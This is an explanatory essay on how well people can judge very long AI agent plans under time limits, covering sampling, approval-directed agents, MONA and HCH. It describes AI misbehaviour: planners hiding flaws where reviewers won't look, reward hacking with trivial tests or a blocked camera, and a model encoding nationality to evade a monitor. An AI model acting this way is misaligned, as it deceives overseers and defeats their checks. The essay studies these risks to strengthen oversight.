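# How reliably people can judge very long action plans in limited time

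## The judge, the time limit and the plan

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions. It runs a program, reads the result, edits a file, perhaps sends a message, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. People who use agents generally want a person to decide whether the work is acceptable, and that decision gets harder as the work gets longer, because agents act faster than people can read. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and Google DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight". The company's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervision becomes more difficult as a system's abilities increasingly exceed the overseer's, "especially at machine scale and speed", so human readers alone cannot oversee sufficiently powerful systems and AI systems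 have to help.

Suppose an agent has to move a company's payroll records from an old database to a new one, and it submits 100,000 steps for approval. A reviewer has one 40-hour working week to decide whether to accept or reject them. Can she tell a good submission from a bad one, and how much would help from AI systems or other people improve her chances?

The 100,000 steps make up the *plan*, which here means any sequence of actions given to a judge, whether or not the agent has carried it out. A *step* is one action in the plan, or one move in an argument or a computation when the judge is evaluating one of those. The *judge*, or overseer, is the person whose verdict counts. Her *budget* is the total human time available for one verdict, so ten reviewers with four hours each have the same budget as one reviewer with forty. *Coverage* is the share of the steps that someone examines.

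*Amplification* means giving the judge helpers, human or AI, so that she can evaluate more than she could alone. Helpers might read the parts she can't get to, or break her question into smaller questions whose answers settle it (*decomposition*). The 40-hour budget counts only human time, so an AI helper can read all 100,000 steps overnight without using any of it. The judge starts using budgeted time when she reads the helper's report and has to decide how much to trust it.

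The judge can make two kinds of error, accepting a bad plan or rejecting a good one. *Reliability* is how often her verdict is right, counting both kinds. A single percentage can mislead. If 99 plans in 100 are good, a judge who accepts every plan without reading it is right 99% of the time. A judge who rejects every plan never lets a bad one through. Neither has told good plans from bad, so the two error rates need separate figures.

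Current agents do work of roughly this size, at least on tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a person needs for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing reporting by The Information, the strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind that figure are estimates, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in such times could shift METR's results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lengths are far shorter for real work inside AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts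 in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

None of these figures is a count of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes a task's horizon, which is the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires, from a "time horizon", which is human working time at a fixed success rate. No standard rate converts one into the other. At a hypothetical pace of one step every five seconds, an agent would reach 100,000 steps in just under six days, and 16 such agents working in parallel would reach that combined total in under nine hours.

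The pressure on the reader's time is real enough. By OpenAI's own data, which the Russian trade-press article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports, each of its researchers now runs about 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day. A researcher who did nothing else for eight hours would have about ten and a half minutes to review each hour of it. Nor could she safely wave it all through, since the agents completed only 35% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. (OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the trend in that percentage is less informative than it looks.)

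### What a random sample catches

The numbers from here on are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose the reviewer needs one minute per step, so in forty hours she checks 2,400 steps, or 2.4% of the plan. Suppose also that she picks the steps at random and notices the flaw in 90% of the flawed steps she checks.

If the plan contains exactly one flawed step, her chance of catching it is 0.024 × 0.9 = 0.0216, or about 2%. If it contains 100 flawed steps scattered through it, her chance of missing every one is about (1 − 0.0216)¹⁰⁰, which is 0.11, so she catches at least one about 89% of the time. More hours help in both cases, though very unequally:

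| Flawed steps in the plan | 40 hours (2.4% coverage) | 400 hours (24% coverage) | 1,667 hours (full coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22% | 90% |
| 10 | 20% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A week of random reading is a decent test of whether a plan is shoddy throughout, but it is almost useless for finding a single fatal step. To have a 50% chance of catching a single flaw, a reviewer would have to read 56% of the plan, which would take about 926 hours.

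The judge could read faster. At ten seconds a step, she would cover 14.4% of the plan, and she would find more flaws overall as long as she still noticed more than 15% of those in the steps she read, compared with 90% at her slower pace. Whether people's accuracy falls that far under time pressure has to be tested, and the answer presumably differs between a misspelt file name and a subtle error in a tax rule.

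False alarms also limit how much a reviewer can check. If the reviewer, or an AI helper that reviews the same way, wrongly flags one good step in a thousand, a plan of 100,000 steps will produce about 100 false alarms. If the plan has one real flaw, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. At half an hour each, clearing up the alarms would take about 50 hours, which is more than the total time allowed.

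Rejecting every plan that raises an alarm doesn't help either. Even in the sample of 2,400 steps, a flawless plan would raise at least one false alarm about 91% of the time, and a plan with a single flaw would raise at least one alarm, true or false, about as often. The rule would therefore reject nearly all plans, good and bad, and its verdicts would carry almost no information. The judge needs a way to settle alarms quickly, and much of the research on amplification proposes ways to do that.

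### Combinations, shared blind spots and a planner who looks ahead

All of this arithmetic depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that a flaw is confined to one step, that reviewers err independently, and that nobody placed the flaw with the reviewer in mind.

In the payroll example, step 12,000 might copy the salary file to a temporary folder, and step 71,000 might make that folder public. Each step is ordinary by itself, and the harm comes from the combination. A plan of 100,000 steps contains about 5 billion pairs, and some harms involve three steps or thirty. At a minute a pair, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 41,000 years to check every pair. Random sampling is no better, because the chance that both harmful steps fall among her 2,400 is about 0.06%, and she would still have to connect them. The steps in most pairs are unrelated, so a program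 that lists every step touching the same folder might cut the 5 billion pairs to a handful. The verdict would then depend on the list being complete and on someone having thought to list steps by folder.

Adding a second reviewer helps much less when both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If each misses 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss the same flaw only 1% of the time, so the second reviewer cuts missed flaws by nine-tenths. Now suppose each still misses 10%, but 8% of flaws are of a kind that neither can see, because they had the same training or because the plan's own summary misled them both. If their other misses are independent, together they miss slightly more than 8%, so the second reviewer cuts missed flaws by only about a fifth. Even a hundred such reviewers would miss at least 8%.

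Shared blind spots matter most for AI helpers, since the cheapest way to get a thousand of them is to run one model a thousand times. In related work on testing safeguards against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend that different people develop and attack a safeguard, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train and grade long-running agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent could score well by having the faults that its graders overlook. None of this work measures how strongly an AI reviewer's misses overlap with a human's or another model's, and the value of amplification depends heavily on that overlap.

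The third assumption fails when the planner can predict where the reviewer will look. A sensible reviewer would read the steps that look risky, such as those that move money or delete records, rather than a random sample. If half of an honest planner's mistakes fall within the 2,400 riskiest-looking steps, reading those steps gives her a 45% chance of catching a single mistake, compared with 2% for a random sample. But a planner that knows her rule and wants a flaw to survive can put it in any of the other 97,600 steps, where she has no chance of catching it. If she instead picks steps at random after she receives the plan, the planner can't predict which ones she will read, but her chance of catching a flaw returns to 2%. She can divide her time between the two methods, and the right division depends on how likely she thinks it is that the planner is trying to hide a flaw.

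Shah and colleagues make much the same distinction, separating mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They hold that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can sharply reduce the risk of mistakes because there is no adversary. For the reviewer of 100,000 steps, the figure is 45% for mistakes and zero for misalignment.

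A random draw keeps the planner from knowing where the judge will look, but the planner may still predict what she will notice and disguise the flawed step well enough that the 90% no longer holds. In a long argument, the error may even be spread across so many steps that nobody can point to it, whether or not anyone intended that. Some proposals, such as debate, therefore add an opponent, a second AI system with a reason to lead the judge to the doubtful step.

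### Before, during and after

Whether the payroll records have already moved greatly affects what the judge can see and what her verdict can still change, though it has not mattered to the discussion so far.

A judge who reads the plan before anything happens can prevent all of the harm, and wrongly rejecting it only causes delay and wastes the work of drawing it up. But she has to predict what each step will do, because none has been carried out yet. A plan for a changing world also has to contain branches, such as what to do if the old database rejects a query. Ten independent two-way branches give 1,024 possible routes, and the agent will take only one of them.

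If the judge approves each step as it comes, she sees the actual results of all earlier steps and can stop the agent at the step that worries her. But this is slow. If she has 40 hours for 100,000 steps, she gets 1.44 seconds per step, and if she took a full minute for each, the agent would spend most of 1,667 hours waiting for her. She also judges each step without knowing what comes later, which is a problem when the harm comes from a combination of steps. At step 12,000 the copy in the temporary folder is still harmless, and she has to remember it 59,000 steps later.

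The third possibility is to judge the finished *trace*, the record of what the agent did, including its messages, tool calls and results. For example, a programmer might review what a coding agent changed overnight. She knows which path the agent took, can inspect the results, and can search the record in any order. She can also skip the steps and check whether the new database works, although Chen and colleagues find across the research on long-running agents that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, and that researchers respond by building signals for individual steps. But a verdict on a trace comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, such as making the salary file public.

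Accuracy measured in one of these positions does not carry over to another. Someone who finds 80% of the faults in finished traces, where the error messages are visible, might find far fewer when judging the same plans before they are carried out.

Any study or real review thus raises the same questions: who read which part of the plan, for how long and at which moment, who helped, whether the helpers were likely to miss the same things as the judge, and how anybody knows what the right verdict was. Researchers can score judges only when they know the right verdict from another source, such as an automatic test or a flaw they planted, and tasks of that kind are not typical of long work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most AI benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, while in real workplaces people may disagree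 about whether someone did a task well even after it is complete. Automatic tests can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite findings that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, came from weak tests or leaked training data. METR relied on human judgement to assess whether AI models could design useful evaluations. Its own staff scored the results and considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes.

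## One overseer with a few hours per action

In the 2010s the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an agent, Arthur, that defers every decision to the judgement of one person, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, and takes the option with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this *approval-directed* behaviour, whereas a goal-directed agent picks whatever it expects to bring about a particular outcome. Hugh rates single steps, and the plan is the sequence of steps Arthur takes, so Hugh never has to judge a plan of 100,000 steps as a whole.

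Christiano uses "at length" to mean a few hours. He imagines that Hugh understands the current situation and has that long to answer the question "how good is this action, from 0 to 1?" Christiano distrusts very long reflection. Somebody who thought about a question for years might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation, and his answer would then be a poor guide to what he wants today. A few hours of thought is close to ordinary life, so Hugh's values and beliefs shouldn't change much, and Arthur can predict his answer more easily.

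A few hours might be enough because rating an action requires much less than rating a future. To rate a whole future, which might span billions of years, Hugh would have to learn things nobody knows yet and decide what kind of society he wants to live in. To rate an action well enough to guide Arthur, Christiano argues, Hugh only needs to know what Arthur knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond and Arthur has to pick a box. Hugh could find the diamond if he investigated for long enough, but he only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence. If Hugh has at least that evidence and thinks for at least as long as Arthur can, then Arthur does as well by predicting Hugh's answer as by predicting where the diamond is.

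On a long plan, though, Arthur's knowledge keeps growing. By step 50,000 of the payroll migration, Arthur has the results of 49,999 earlier steps, any of which might matter for the next one. At ten seconds per result, Hugh would need about 139 hours to read them before rating a single step. Christiano expects AI assistants to shorten this reading time, but he considers it one of the key open questions whether they can help people understand everything that their AI systems understand.

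The arrangement also limits the quality of decisions to the ability of the weaker of the two, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. If Hugh can't see the point of a brilliant chess move, he rates it low and Arthur doesn't play it. Christiano accepts this because he expects approval-directed agents to fail mildly. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur does lacklustre work and Hugh soon notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to conceal the problem. But Christiano concedes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that searches for the highest rating would find those actions.

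Arthur's choices also depend on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. An agent that took 100 independent risks of this size would have only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Hugh could get Arthur to take a safe detour instead by rating it at, say, 0.995 even when the bridge is sound. On a long plan, Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a failure would be, because small risks add up over the steps.

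### Rating a sample and predicting the rest

If Hugh spent four hours on each of 100,000 steps, he would need 200 years of full-time work. Christiano proposes that Hugh rate a tiny random sample of the steps and that a model predict how he would rate the rest.

Whenever the system needs Hugh's opinion, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, for example 0.001%. It sends Hugh the step and the relevant context only if the coin comes up heads, and he can return his rating long after the system has acted. Either way, the system predicts what Hugh would say if the coin came up heads and acts on that prediction. This works only if the system can't predict how the coin will land.

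At that rate, Hugh would see one step of the payroll plan on average. Christiano thinks one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. He wouldn't reduce the probability of review to zero, because Hugh has to stay in practice and the model needs examples. A good model may need few. For example, anyone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. If the model is good, any remaining failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake Hugh would have made himself.

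The model then rates every step, but Hugh can rate only ten in forty hours, at four hours each. If the model misjudges one step in a thousand, the plan contains about 100 wrong predictions, but there is only about a 1% chance that any of them is among Hugh's ten steps. Pooling ratings from a thousand similar plans would expose about ten such errors, enough to show that the model has a problem. But the sample would still almost certainly miss a single fatal step.

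Hugh also needs something he can rate. Christiano admits that many AI systems can't explain their behaviour to a person in even the weakest sense. It's much easier to train an agent to fly a drone by rewarding good flights than to build one that can tell Hugh why a particular motor command was right.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

All of this assumes that Hugh can recognise a good action he couldn't have thought of himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), denies this for the most powerful systems. Point 28 of "AGI Ruin", his numbered list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's website, is that a system smarter than people will search through options they never consider, so they can't mentally check all the possibilities. Point 29 is that people can't tell whether an output's consequences will be good by inspecting it, because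 those consequences depend on the real world, which nobody fully understands.

Point 30 is about what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argues that any such act people can't already carry out would depend on facts that the AI had worked out and they hadn't, so they couldn't trace its results from their own knowledge. If people could foresee every effect of a system's actions, the system would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He concludes that no output powerful enough to matter could be made safe to use by having humans check it first.

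Some of these points apply to the payroll plan more than others. The reviewer wants an acceptable migration rather than the best possible one, so she can ignore most of the options the agent rejected, though she still has to foresee what the chosen steps will do in combination. The effects are also easier to predict, because she can run the migration on a copy of the database and look at the result. She can't test a year-long negotiation with suppliers this way, and every step changes how people behave before the next one, so the errors in her forecast accumulate as the plan gets longer. Point 30 hardly applies to a plan that competent people could have written themselves, given years to do it.

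Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim that humans couldn't verify such proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also rejects the idea of a pivotal act, since AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions. He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When readers asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it, ask why the programmer made each choice, and insist on good tests. Someone could deliberately build computer hardware that only looks useful, but Christiano thinks this is much harder than building useful hardware, and that it is easier to recognise an argument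 that exposes the fake than to make the fake.

In many of these examples, the checker can try out a finished product. People test a graphics chip by running it, for instance, not by inspecting every transistor. Such examples are better evidence that people can judge a long plan by its results, afterwards or on a test copy, than that they can judge it by reading the steps beforehand.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that even finished products are hard to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that most of the goods in his house have flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when buying because he didn't know what to look for, so the makers had little reason to fix them. He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI systems, and puts "approximately-zero probability" on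 Christiano being basically right about how easy checking is.

Two of his examples resemble a long plan. In one, 100 workers build an expensive product that works only if every one of them does the job correctly, and nobody can afford repeated full tests. When the product fails, a worker who made one small connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether that part was at fault. In the other, a contractor delivers a large piece of code, and the buyer wants to know that it does what it should and has no security holes. Software exists that proves programs correct, but specifying exactly what the buyer wants in its language would be at least as much work as writing the code.

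The example of the 100 workers is less discouraging for a reviewer who only has to accept or reject the plan. If each worker is right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time, but she can reject the plan after a failed trial run without knowing whose part failed. She can't rely on a trial run when the plan can run only once, or when it has a flaw that the trial wouldn't reveal, such as a security hole.

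Several people replied that Wentworth had refuted the claim that checking is easy, which nobody had made. They were defending only the claim that checking is easier than producing. A buyer can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to build one. A hidden flaw in the chair counts against Christiano only if making a better chair would be easier than spotting the flaw. Another reply was that Wentworth had generalized from "some properties are hard to verify" to "most important ones are". He answered that a single hard-to-verify property is enough if people's survival depends on it, and gave strategic deception as an example.

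For a long plan, the difference between the two claims is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a person would need ten minutes to produce each of the 100,000 steps and one minute to check it. Checking is then ten times easier than producing, as Christiano would expect, but it still takes 1,667 hours, about 42 times the forty-hour budget. It would have to be more than 400 times easier to fit.

How well a person can judge work also depends on how much of it he reviews at once. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post described working on code with a colleague. If the colleague takes over and writes the next step, the participant gets lost. If the colleague finishes the whole feature, the participant can review it much faster than he could have built it, but he often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project. Hugh rates single steps,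 which by this account are about the worst unit to review unless an assistant supplies the missing context.

### A judge inside the agent

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies how safe AI might be built on principles similar to the brain's, restated two problems with approval-directed agents that Abram Demski had raised in 2018. Byrnes uses "plan" for any idea an AI considers while deciding what to do, most of which it never carries out. Even one such plan could be difficult or impossible for a person to inspect, because it exists only in the terms of the AI's own inscrutable model of the world. There are also too many plans for a person to judge. Byrnes says a human considers several per second, and he estimates that an AI doing useful work would need billions or trillions of evaluations. At four hours each, a billion evaluations would take one person two million years of full-time work.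 A learned substitute therefore has to judge the plans, which causes problems when its ratings differ from the ones the person would have given.

The reason for putting a judge in that position is that it might remove the incentive to deceive. If an agent tries to maximise the rating that Hugh will eventually give, tricking Hugh is a good strategy. If a model of Hugh as he is now rates each idea before the agent acts on it, the idea of tricking Hugh gets a low rating and the agent drops it. Byrnes sees something similar in people who take pride in honesty because someone they admire values it. They usually won't consider fooling that person into thinking them honest, even if they are sure they could get away with it. Byrnes regards this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, but he doesn't know whether it leads to safe AI. He doubts that Christiano's methods of building the substitute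 would work very well.

The other problem is that Christiano's ceiling is lower here. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. Today's Hugh doesn't know what that means, so an imitation of him has no useful opinion of it either, whereas Hugh himself could at least spend his few hours asking questions.

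An accurate substitute can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky notes in point 20 that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, so the best model of their ratings predicts those errors too. Rating more ideas makes this worse, because a substitute that wrongly approves one bad idea in a million will approve about a thousand in a billion. The agent looks for the highest rating, so it will tend to pick ideas that the substitute overrates.

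### Rewarding foresight instead of results

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, uses the kind of judgement Hugh makes and limits what the agent can learn to do with it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deals with hacks that take several steps, where at least two steps are needed together and neither is enough alone. The two-step leak of the salary file would be an example if the agent had learned it because it earned a high reward.

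MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at step *i* to choose the action that maximises its total reward from then on:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + rᵢ₊₂ + … + r_T

Here T is the last step, and later rewards may count for less. An early action can therefore become more likely purely because of what it makes possible later, even if no person understands the connection. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

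rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The agent can still learn steps that only pay off later, but it learns them because the overseer expects them to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues allow the approval to come from people, AI models, prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it doesn't depend on observing what the action led to. They prove, within a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a rater think that an action is better than it is.

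They tested MONA in three deliberately simple settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote tests for a problem, earning reward if the tests were correct, and then wrote a program, earning reward if the program passed those tests. The model could game this reward by writing tests that were correct but trivial. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, described an example in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in which the only test is that an empty list should give zero and the program always returns zero. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training reached a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its programs were much better.

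In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan would perform, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for references to it. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to encode the nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect.

The third was a small grid world, in which an agent moves boxes under a camera and should score with one of them. It can instead block the camera's view with a box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the figures in the first two rows below from data that the DeepMind group had released, and added the third from a small experiment of his own:

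| Training | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures make the short horizon's contribution to this success look clearer than it is. Filan objected that in the programming setting, an overseer who rewards only correctness would rate trivial tests as highly as good ones, so nothing would steer the agent away from them. Lindner replied that the model would have no initial tendency to write trivial tests and no reward for starting. He added that the language model grading the tests probably gave slightly higher scores to thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. His group hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considers the imperfect grader a realistic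 stand-in for a person, who would find a single trivial test odd without recognising the scheme behind it. MONA may therefore need an overseer who slightly dislikes the first step of a hack, a much weaker requirement than detecting the hack.

Lindner also accepted that this can fail. The danger is an overseer who correctly foresees that an action will lead to a good-looking result but can't see the objectionable way it gets there. Filan's example was an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The overseer can tell that it will hit the target and approves without knowing how. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are consistent with this. Multi-step hacking could return even with a short horizon when approval depended on outcomes, whereas noise in the overseer's foresight often did little damage.

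MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. In the programming setting, the model sometimes wrote a separate rule for every input in its own tests, and the researchers had to penalise long programs to discourage this.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much this training method reduces performance, because the measured reward was wrong by design and avoiding the hack improved the real results. Farquhar and colleagues expect that agents trained this way won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer understands. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They advised against training the systems of early 2025 this way because the risks it guards against were still limited.

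Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 shows much of a ceiling. Lee thought hard about the move, and the commentators found it unusual rather than foolish, so a top player might have rated it well. Some computer openings look wrong until a person has followed them ten moves ahead, but that is a small part of a typical game of about 200 moves. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to test directly how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects such agents to become significantly better than humans, because he can recognise a great research proposal that he would never have come up with. This is the same claim Christiano makes about checking, and MONA's usefulness depends on it.

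MONA changes what kind of 100,000-step plan the judge is likely to receive. Without it, the agent might learn to copy the salary file because that makes a rewarding step possible later. With MONA, the later reward doesn't affect the earlier choice, so the agent doesn't learn to copy the file for that reason. Harmful combinations can still arise by accident, and the agent may still have acquired a harmful aim in some other way. MONA also needs an approval for every step in training, and no person can supply that many at a few hours each.

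Heath, an independent researcher, therefore tested what happens when a model supplies the approval. He trained one classifier to predict whether a step belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn how to cheat at it. The second classifier also needed examples of steps that belonged to a hack. Such examples are easy to get in a 4×4 grid, but the case for MONA is that it should work when nobody can recognise the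 hack.

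## A tree of reviewers with a short time each

One person with a few hours per step can rate only a handful of steps. Christiano's next idea is to give Hugh copies of Hugh as helpers. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

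The process ends if Hugh answers easy questions himself and passes on only questions that are simpler than the one he received. If he always passed his question on, he would never get an answer. For example, Hugh might be able to prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three smaller results. He asks a different copy of himself to prove each one, and a copy that gets stuck asks other copies to prove even smaller results. Copies that need no help send their proofs back to whoever asked, and each Hugh uses the proofs he receives to answer his own question. A copy can also report that it made no progress.

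If the questions don't get simpler, the definition doesn't pick out a single set of answers. One reader worried about a "universal answer" that would persuade every Hugh who reads it to repeat it. Christiano agreed that somebody would have to rule out such solutions.

### A payroll plan in five levels

Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide thinking among many people, gives each worker 15 minutes. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that the person at the top can handle a plan she has no time to read by using *pointers*. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of text, and a worker can pass it on without opening it.

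Suppose she divides the 100,000 steps of the payroll migration into ten blocks of 10,000 and asks one helper per block whether anything in it makes the plan unacceptable. Each helper divides their block among ten more people, and after two more rounds, 10,000 people have ten steps each. At a minute per step, they finish reading in ten minutes. They report to the 1,000 people above them, each of whom combines ten reports into one, and so on until she reads ten short reports and gives her verdict.

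The tree needs 11,111 people working 15 minutes each, or about 2,778 hours in total, while one person could read every step in 1,667 hours. The tree's total is 69 times the forty-hour budget, so it fits the budget only if nearly all the reviewers are AI systems.

Dividing the plan into consecutive blocks is also a poor way to find the two-step leak of the salary file. Steps 12,000 and 71,000 go to different helpers, so only the person at the top can connect them, and each detail must pass through four reports to reach her. If a detail has a 90% chance of being included in each report, she receives both about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

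She would do better to divide by question. She could first ask for every place the plan copies salary data to, and get a list that includes the temporary folder. She could then ask who will be able to open each of those places when the plan is finished. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) divides its example this way. A person comparing two designs for a public transit system asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about usefulness leads to questions about capacity, delays and the groups each design serves badly, and the question about capacity leads to questions about current ridership and bottlenecks. Combining the answers still requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable.

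### A billion days of thought

A reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine HCH solving if each person had one day and ten questions to ask, with ten levels in total. He guessed that it was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could use pointers, and added that most people weren't so optimistic. Counting the person at the top as level one, the total is

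1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about three million years. If everyone asked all ten questions at once, the final answer could arrive in about ten days. If each question depended on the answer to the one before, the copies would have to work one after another, and the answer would take the full three million years.

Nobody plans to staff such a tree. HCH requires perfect copies of one person, each of whom pauses whenever he asks a question and then continues as if no time had passed. Ought points out that nobody can save a real person's state of mind and resume from it, so a real version would need a new worker to continue from the previous one's notes.

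HCH is therefore a standard to imitate, and even imitating it is difficult. *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier version of the definition on the reference website Arbital, points out that nobody can obtain ratings from HCH, so conventional training can't use them as feedback. A model can instead learn to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. Christiano notes that such a system can't be more capable than the predictor inside it, and suspects it would be less capable.

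*Iterated amplification*, also called iterated distillation and amplification, tries to build such a model gradually. In the amplification part, a person answers questions with help from several copies of the current model. In the distillation part, the model learns to give the group's answers quickly and without help. Christiano and colleagues run four processes at once:

1. The person receives a question, asks the model a subquestion, reads its answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing her own answer. The researchers record all her choices.
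2. They train an imitator to predict those choices, because she can't work through enough questions herself.
3. The imitator takes her place and answers many more questions with the model's help.
4. The model trains on these questions and answers.

The model's answers are random at first, so the person can only answer questions she could have answered alone. The model learns to answer those. She can then answer slightly harder questions by dividing them into easy ones, and the model learns to answer the harder ones too.

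If training worked perfectly and each person had ten copies of the model to consult, the model would match one person-day of work after one round, 11 person-days after two, and 111 after three. After ten rounds it would match about 1.1 billion person-days. Real people would have worked only on the recorded examples.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. The program would split 32 moves into two sets of 16. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. At 15 minutes a call, 24,000 calls would take a person 6,000 hours, or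 three working years.

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more, and say that these experiments give no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real problems. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), describes the idea as in its "very early stages".

Even a perfect tree whose reviewers think for three million years in total would differ from one person who thought for three million years. Each reviewer has at most a day of continuous thought, and has to fit what she learns into a message that someone else can absorb in part of a day. An accountant who has studied a company's payroll for a year may notice an odd entry because she remembers thousands of normal ones. If 365 people study it for a day each, none of them has that memory. People can divide other work, such as checking that 100,000 records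 match their copies, with almost no loss.

### How errors travel upward

If the person at the top divides her question badly, the whole answer is wrong, however good her helpers are. Ought adds that a wrong answer from the middle of the tree can also spoil the result if the people who use it aren't careful. The tree may even fail when everyone acts sensibly on what they can see, because nobody sees enough to notice the problem.

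For a plan with a single flawed step, the number of levels matters more than the number of people. In the payroll tree, five people have to pass the flaw along, from the reader at the bottom to the judge at the top. If each of them recognises it and treats it correctly 90% of the time, the judge rejects the plan for the right reason in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases, compared with a 2% chance for the lone reviewer who read a random sample for forty hours. A plan ten times longer needs only one more level, which lowers the 59% to 53%.

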